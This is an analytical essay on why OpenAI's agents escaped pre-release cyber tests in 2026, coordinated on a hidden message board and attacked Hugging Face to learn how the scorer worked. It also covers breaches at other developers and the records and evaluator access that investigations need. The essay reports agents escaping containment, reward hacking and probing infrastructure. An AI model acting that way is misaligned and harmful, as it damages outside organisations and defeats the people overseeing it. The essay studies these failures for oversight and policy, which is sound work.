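These percentages are guesses, but they show how much the total depends on what the emails said. If the employees had asked for exactly this monitoring and this rule, the first figure would be 100% and the total 81%, which is above the ATSB's 66% standard. On the present evidence, the refusal falls short of that standard. If the reporting is accurate, the refusal was still a bad decision, because the employees had identified a real weakness months before it mattered.

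### Warnings that staff saw and did not understand

OpenAI's staff might also have failed to stop the breach because they did not recognise what they were seeing. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using a message board. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not know the board existed or understand the significance of the agents' messages. People in one part of the company had information that people elsewhere needed, which is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy at NASA.

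The company accepts some of this criticism. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post it published the same day says that they "should" have.

These events are well documented, but they do not show why people responded as they did. The on-call staff might have let the test continue on 27 June because most such alerts are harmless, because nobody had told them that escaping agents were an emergency, or because they knew that a release depended on the results. Only the last reason would support the structural claim, and OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. The decision would look more reasonable if the team had handled many similar alerts that spring, all of them harmless.

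The restart on 7 July is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI might have been hurrying to meet a deadline, or it might have thought it had found and repaired a software fault. It had blocked the weaknesses it knew about, which is consistent with the second explanation. A message from 5 or 6 July about the consequences of delaying the tests would support the first.

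Keeping the tests switched off for another week would have prevented an attack on those dates, but it would have prevented a later one only if staff had used the time to investigate the message board. OpenAI might have achieved more by shutting the board down in late May, when a team first noticed it. The prototype's agents, which rebuilt the board in July, had gone through training while the first one was in use. An earlier shutdown would have given them less opportunity to learn that a message board was useful.

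### Training and the unsolved tasks

OpenAI also blames the way it trained the prototype. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score by a method they did not intend. OpenAI reviewed records of a training run that contributed to the prototype and found that agents probed the systems around them more as the run went on. They were sometimes rewarded after doing so, which would have reinforced the behaviour. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate.

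This explanation predicts the increase during training, but OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed" to the behaviour in July. Retraining the model without those rewards would test whether they did, as with the flattering GPT-4o update.

The test probably added to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI let some agents reason about the tasks for far longer than its products allow.

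This is strong evidence that the unsolved tasks drew agents to the message board. The attack needs a further explanation, because the agents had already found a way to produce an answer to any task without doing the work. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents had confirmed this within hours of finding each other. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept their answers as legitimate. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

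OpenAI can measure the effect of such conditions by experiment. In preliminary tests after the breach, it gave agents the instructions and supporting software it uses in its products, and found that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It could repeat the experiment in a better-sealed environment, removing the unsolved tasks or allowing less time for each task.

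The agents' training and tasks help explain why they attacked, but not why OpenAI failed to notice, so this explanation is compatible with the one based on missed warnings. Time pressure may also have affected the training. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it hard to fix them all. A developer with more time might repair more. An investigator could test this by looking for faults that staff reported but did not fix, and the reasons they gave.

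### Carelessness at OpenAI

Some critics think OpenAI's security was worse than it should have been. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, told the Times that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI. He blamed very bad security and sloppy training, but added that other developers were not much better.

Outside researchers had found weaknesses elsewhere in the company. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI about a flaw that could have let it read employees' internal messages. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private conversations on a compromised device. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report languished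 until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500, according to DT Next.

A company that is slow to act on outsiders' warnings may also be slow to act on its own employees', so these episodes are some evidence for the explanation. But the flaws were in messaging and in ChatGPT, not in the system that was supposed to contain the agents, and OpenAI says it had tested that system before the incident. The episodes also cannot show that OpenAI was worse than its competitors unless somebody searched the competitors' systems equally hard.

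Poor security and competition could both be causes, since a company racing its competitors may neglect security. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, makes a broader version of this claim. It calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. No court has ruled on these allegations. The effect of a culture is as hard to test here as it was in the air-crash investigations. The claim would be much stronger if the state could show that the people who made the decisions of 27 June and 7 July had been thinking about growth.

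The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The number makes it harder to treat the July breach as an isolated event. However, some of the incidents came after the breach, so they cannot all have been warnings that executives ignored beforehand.

Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If other developers had similar breaches, habits peculiar to OpenAI would be a weaker explanation for this one. OpenAI could still be at fault, because every developer might be careless.

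### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. The Times article also names Google and reports that none of the three companies had known what its models were doing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

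All four companies face competition. If competition had caused the breaches, they would probably have occurred at several competing developers, as they did. But any other cause common to the four would have produced the same pattern, so the competitive explanation could hardly have failed this hoop test. A comparison with an organisation that runs similar tests on AI agents but has nothing to sell would be more useful.

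The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, might provide an example of a similar failure without commercial competition. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later described incidents involving the institute and the AI testing company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face breach. If a model escaped from a test that the institute had designed and run, commercial competition was not necessary for such a failure. If the fault lay in something a developer had supplied, the incident would be much weaker evidence for that conclusion.

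Another possible explanation is that several developers used the same contractor, Irregular, and it made the same mistake for each of them. This fails a hoop test for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running those tests on its own infrastructure, but it may still explain some of the other breaches. Investigators could check by finding out who set up each test, which should be much easier than establishing anyone's motives.

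Similar test designs offer a more direct explanation. To find out the most a model can do, a developer removes its usual safeguards, asks it to attack something and gives it plenty of time. Two teams could do this independently and both leave a gap in the barrier around the test. Anthropic's description of its own tests as misconfigured fits this explanation, as does the large difference OpenAI found when it restored its usual instructions. But the design of cyber tests cannot explain everything, because OpenAI's agents first escaped in May during training, and another agent also escaped during training in September.

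The models had also become more capable. A gap in the barrier does little harm if no model can find it, so a developer could have run careless tests for years without a breach. Greater capability explains the timing better than competition does, because the four companies were already competing before their models could find such gaps. The companies are still responsible, since each chose to test a more capable model without making sure that its barriers were still adequate. Competition might have affected that choice, and evidence that a developer had put off strengthening its barriers to save time would support this.

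The breaches may also look more closely connected than they were because the companies disclosed them within a few months. After OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, other developers had a strong reason to search their own records. Anthropic announced its breaches nine days later, although they had begun in April.

OpenAI has the most known incidents, according to DT Next, which fits Kokotajlo's view that something was wrong there in particular. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests each company ran and how thoroughly it checked them afterwards. If OpenAI ran ten times as many tests as Meta, it would have about ten times as many breaches even if the two were equally careful. A company that searched its records more thoroughly would also appear to have a worse problem.

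## What records an investigation of an AI developer would need

Outsiders know that OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July 2026, but not who made that decision, what that person knew about the agents' message board, or whether anyone mentioned a release date. Records from the time could settle much of this. Many of them probably exist, because software companies plan their work in dated chat messages and shared documents. But the public has nothing for any AI developer that compares with the NASA archive Vaughan used.

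### Records for each link

Most structural claims about AI developers involve a similar chain of causes: a competitor's plans bring a release date forward, the earlier date leaves less time for testing or monitoring, and the missing work would have prevented some harm. The table lists the records an investigator would need to test the links inside the company.

| Record | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
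|---|---|---|
| Release plans, with every earlier version | The date moved forward just after news of a competitor's launch | Managers fixed the date before they knew the competitor's plans |
| Test plans and changes to them | Staff cut tests after the date moved | Staff cut them before it moved, or cut them equally for releases with no deadline |
| Minutes of launch decisions | Managers answered a tester's doubts by citing the date | Managers gave a technical reason and would have accepted a delay |
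| Requests for staff or computing power | Managers refused more safety requests just before launches | Managers refused the same share all year |
| Pay and promotion rules | Staff earned more for releasing on time | A delay for safety cost nobody anything |

Earlier versions of a plan matter more than the final one, because they show whether the release date moved before the test plan shrank.

Refused requests are hard to interpret without the granted ones, since managers refuse some requests at any time of year. Requests made just before a launch may also be larger or less well prepared. Staff who expect a refusal stop asking, which leaves no record.

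Interviews can fill that gap. They are also the best way to learn what people thought a warning meant, such as OpenAI's security alert of 27 June. Memories fade and colleagues' stories converge, so an investigator should talk to people early and separately. But investigators know better what to ask once they have read the documents, as Vaughan had when she met NASA's central managers. Two rounds of interviews, one within days and one after the reading, would give both advantages.

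### Six days at OpenAI

The most open inquiry into an incident at an AI developer so far is probably the one that OpenAI invited after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out its terms and limits in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

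OpenAI first planned to host the investigators on its premises for two days at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August to address gaps they had found, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, found by searching for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

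The same check would work on management's records. An investigator could take 100 decisions that staff mention in their messages and count how many appear in the minutes the company supplied.

Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to study those decisions. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered:

- the models involved;
- their instructions;
- their actions;
- their reasoning;
- any concealment;
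- any collaboration between agents;
- whether the test itself had contributed, which OpenAI asked them to add.

Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI investigated the breach. The investigators record that OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, but its reasons were also out of scope. They asked to meet researchers who were looking into the incident, and spoke to nine in some depth about the agents and the data.

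The investigators could not run the prototype responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but said they might have missed it if it had.

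OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators were allowed to say whether anything important had been removed, and they wrote that nothing had, apart from the removals they noted. They also admitted that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected how they drafted and edited the report. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell whether they left a point out because it was minor or because it was awkward.

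Platformer pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did. In July, Fortune (2026) complained that the company had not explained how failures in its internal controls might have allowed the breach. OpenAI's technical report later explained part of this, but the outside investigators could not check the explanation because they had not seen the report and confirming it was outside their scope.

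### Root causes in training and in management

METR had asked for something larger in late July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants developers to log such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, an inquiry into the worst ones. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. The researchers would need to:

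- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- read complete transcripts, or work in the environments where the incidents happened;
- interview staff;
- search the training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred there.

METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

METR uses "root cause" mainly to mean a cause in the model's training, so most of this access would help to explain why agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why nobody stopped them. Only the staff interviews could easily explain the lack of intervention, and only if the interviewers asked about release dates, refused requests and the decision to restart. Without those questions, an inquiry could have all the access on the list and still learn nothing about competition.

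Some critics object to relying on the developer's consent. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, wrote that as far as they knew, the only people to examine the breach had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, that can compel documents and testimony. A coalition of AI policy and research leaders asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation, as MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. In October, around 400 scientists called for an international body to keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

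The power to compel testimony would help most with the claim about monitoring at OpenAI, since an investigator could demand the emails in which executives reportedly refused monitoring. But air-crash investigators also depend on rules that apply before an accident, such as the requirement that airliners carry flight recorders. After an accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage and its records. A subpoena cannot recover a chat message that the company's software deleted after 30 days. An AI developer's equivalent of a flight recorder would be a rule requiring it to keep release plans, test plans and the messages about them for several years.

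### Courts, Congress and employees

Several bodies can already compel documents, although finding the cause of an incident is not their main purpose. In an American lawsuit, discovery lets each side demand the other's records and question its witnesses under oath. This can produce evidence that a well-resourced inquiry missed, such as the call to shore about the Deepwater Horizon's pressure test.

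The families' suits against OpenAI could also make records of GPT-4o's test schedule public, and California's suit could do the same for the monitoring emails. California sued on 16 November 2026, so its case was still at an early stage in December. Judges can keep documents secret, and a settlement can end a case before a trial makes them public. Plaintiffs also look for proof of fault, so the emails they quote will not be a fair sample.

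Employees who come forward can tell an investigator which documents to ask for. The two who described their emails to the New York Times provided the best public evidence that OpenAI's release dates affected its monitoring. But they can't easily provide the comparison needed to interpret that evidence, such as how often executives approved similar requests. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some employees who report catastrophic risks, so more may come forward, at least to officials.

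Congressional inquiries can examine motive most thoroughly, because a committee can subpoena records and choose its own questions. The House committee's report on the 737 MAX traced one design goal through seven years of Boeing's emails. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September 2026. That month, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC can compel documents and testimony, but must generally keep them confidential while it investigates. It would normally look for unfair or deceptive conduct, so it might not examine a rushed test if no customer was deceived.

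### Reporting and audit laws

Laws that require developers to report incidents are a more reliable source of dates than of the reasons for managers' decisions. Under the California act, a large developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not have to explain any decision by managers, and the public cannot request a copy. New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of 72 hours but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

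The EU asks for more under its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from these developers and fine those that don't comply. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed adds that the developer should describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. Like METR, though, the code concentrates on the model's outputs and the safeguards that failed, so a developer could report fully without mentioning any deadline its staff faced.

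Illinois legislators have proposed yearly audits by an outside firm to check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. These audits would create a regular record that includes years in which nothing went wrong, which most inquiries have no records of. But a company can pass an audit while a problem grows, as Wells Fargo did. The audits would help to test whether incentives and competition caused a failure only if the auditors also recorded when and why the company had changed its rules or plans.

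### Evaluators inside the building

The voluntary route changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They could draw only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review, although it did neither.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted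 material. The team cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

METR's first large study under closer access measured how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the study took 11 weeks and used interviews and informal staff polls. It did not investigate an incident. But it shows that outsiders can spend months inside a developer asking people how they work, and the same team could ask why a test plan changed.

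The redactions in that study were more serious than those OpenAI made in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the study, METR explains that it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it used that right. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Readers at least know that something important is missing, which is better than a report that looks complete.

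Independent evaluators had asked for a wider remit in an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said that embedded teams should examine serious incidents and companies' oversight and operational practices as well as the models, and asked for full editorial control. METR later proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters.

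The developers still choose who evaluates them. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that labs' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. The polluting plants in Gujarat had similar leverage over their auditors. METR took no money from OpenAI for the August investigation, which removes one source of pressure. But an organisation that studies the most capable models needs developers to give it access again next year. A public body could assign evaluators to developers by lottery, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors and plants, if there were enough qualified teams.

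### An illustrative study of testing time

Evaluators with access to several developers could directly test one part of the competitive explanation. The following design is illustrative, and all its figures are invented.

For each major release, the evaluators would count the days from when testers received the final model to the decision to launch it. They would compare releases that faced a competitor's announced launch within the next two weeks with releases that did not. They would make this comparison within each developer, so that a habitually careful company would not distort the result.

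Suppose five developers supply records of 40 releases, 12 of which faced a competitor's announced launch. Testing took 20 days on average for those 12 and 26 days for the other 28, with a standard deviation of 12 days in each group. The standard error of the six-day difference is

12 × √(1/12 + 1/28) ≈ 4.1 days.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 14 fewer days of testing to two more, so an effect of nearly a quarter of the testing time would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evaluators would need about 150 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if releases by the same developer resemble each other. Few developers release major models often enough to provide that many soon.

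Developers also anticipate unannounced launches. If half of the 28 supposedly unpressured teams had heard rumours and hurried as much as the pressured teams, the study would measure a true effect of 12 days as six. The study cannot detect constant pressure either. If competition had cut every developer's testing from 60 days to 25, the two groups would look the same, and the result could be misread as showing that competition made no difference.

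Selective disclosure could mislead in either direction. A developer that had rushed several launches might refuse to take part or might leave out an embarrassing release. It might also count testing days from when testers first received a rough version of the model. Evaluators could limit this by publishing their definitions beforehand and checking their list of releases against every model the company had released. Even then, the number of testing days is a crude measure, since 50 testers may learn more in a week than five do in a month.

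A better version would use the dated plans to compare how many days of testing each team had planned before a competitor's announcement with how many it carried out afterwards. If a team cut testing soon after the announcement, it would be much harder to attribute the cut to a model that was easy to test or a team that was confident. The evaluators could repeat the calculation for announcements made after testing had finished. Those announcements cannot have shortened the tests, so an apparent effect would mean the method was flawed.

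### Reasons for limiting access

Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This is a good reason to keep some technical information secret, since an account of how agents escaped from a test could show others how to do it. But these concerns apply much less to the records in the table, such as the date on which a manager shortened a test, which would not help anyone attack a computer.

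Release plans are commercially sensitive, at least until the release, so an evaluator could wait six months before publishing them. Records of computing power are harder to handle, because an investigator may need to know how much computing power additional monitoring would have required. The investigator might publish the share that went to monitoring and leave out the total. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to disputes and redactions.

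Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. One said the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time. Both measures would protect secrets but make it somewhat harder to investigate management. An engineer is less likely to say that her manager refused a request if a colleague is listening. Evaluators confined to one developer could not run the study of testing time unless separate teams used the same definitions and pooled their counts.

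Liability also makes developers cautious about disclosure, since a frank account of a bad decision may become evidence against the company. If the company's lawyers run the internal inquiry, their communications may be privileged, and Anthropic withholds privileged material from METR. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so an investigator can still ask the people involved what happened and read the plans they wrote before lawyers were involved. In aviation, American law partly solves the liability problem by keeping the safety board's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, while victims can still seek the original documents and question witnesses. A similar rule for AI incidents would weaken the liability argument against disclosure, though families might object that a public finding of fault would have helped their case.

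An evaluator with full access to a developer's records could publish the sequence of dates, with names and technical details removed, so that readers can check the order. Developers could argue that a trusted evaluator should publish only its verdict. But if it announced only that competition had not affected a launch, readers could not tell whether it had found a test plan that predated the release date or had simply believed the managers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, makes a more general case against publishing only verdicts. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are not settled, and that safety standards cannot develop if they rest on opaque judgement. The same argument applies to tracing a developer's decisions, because the methods for doing so are no more settled.
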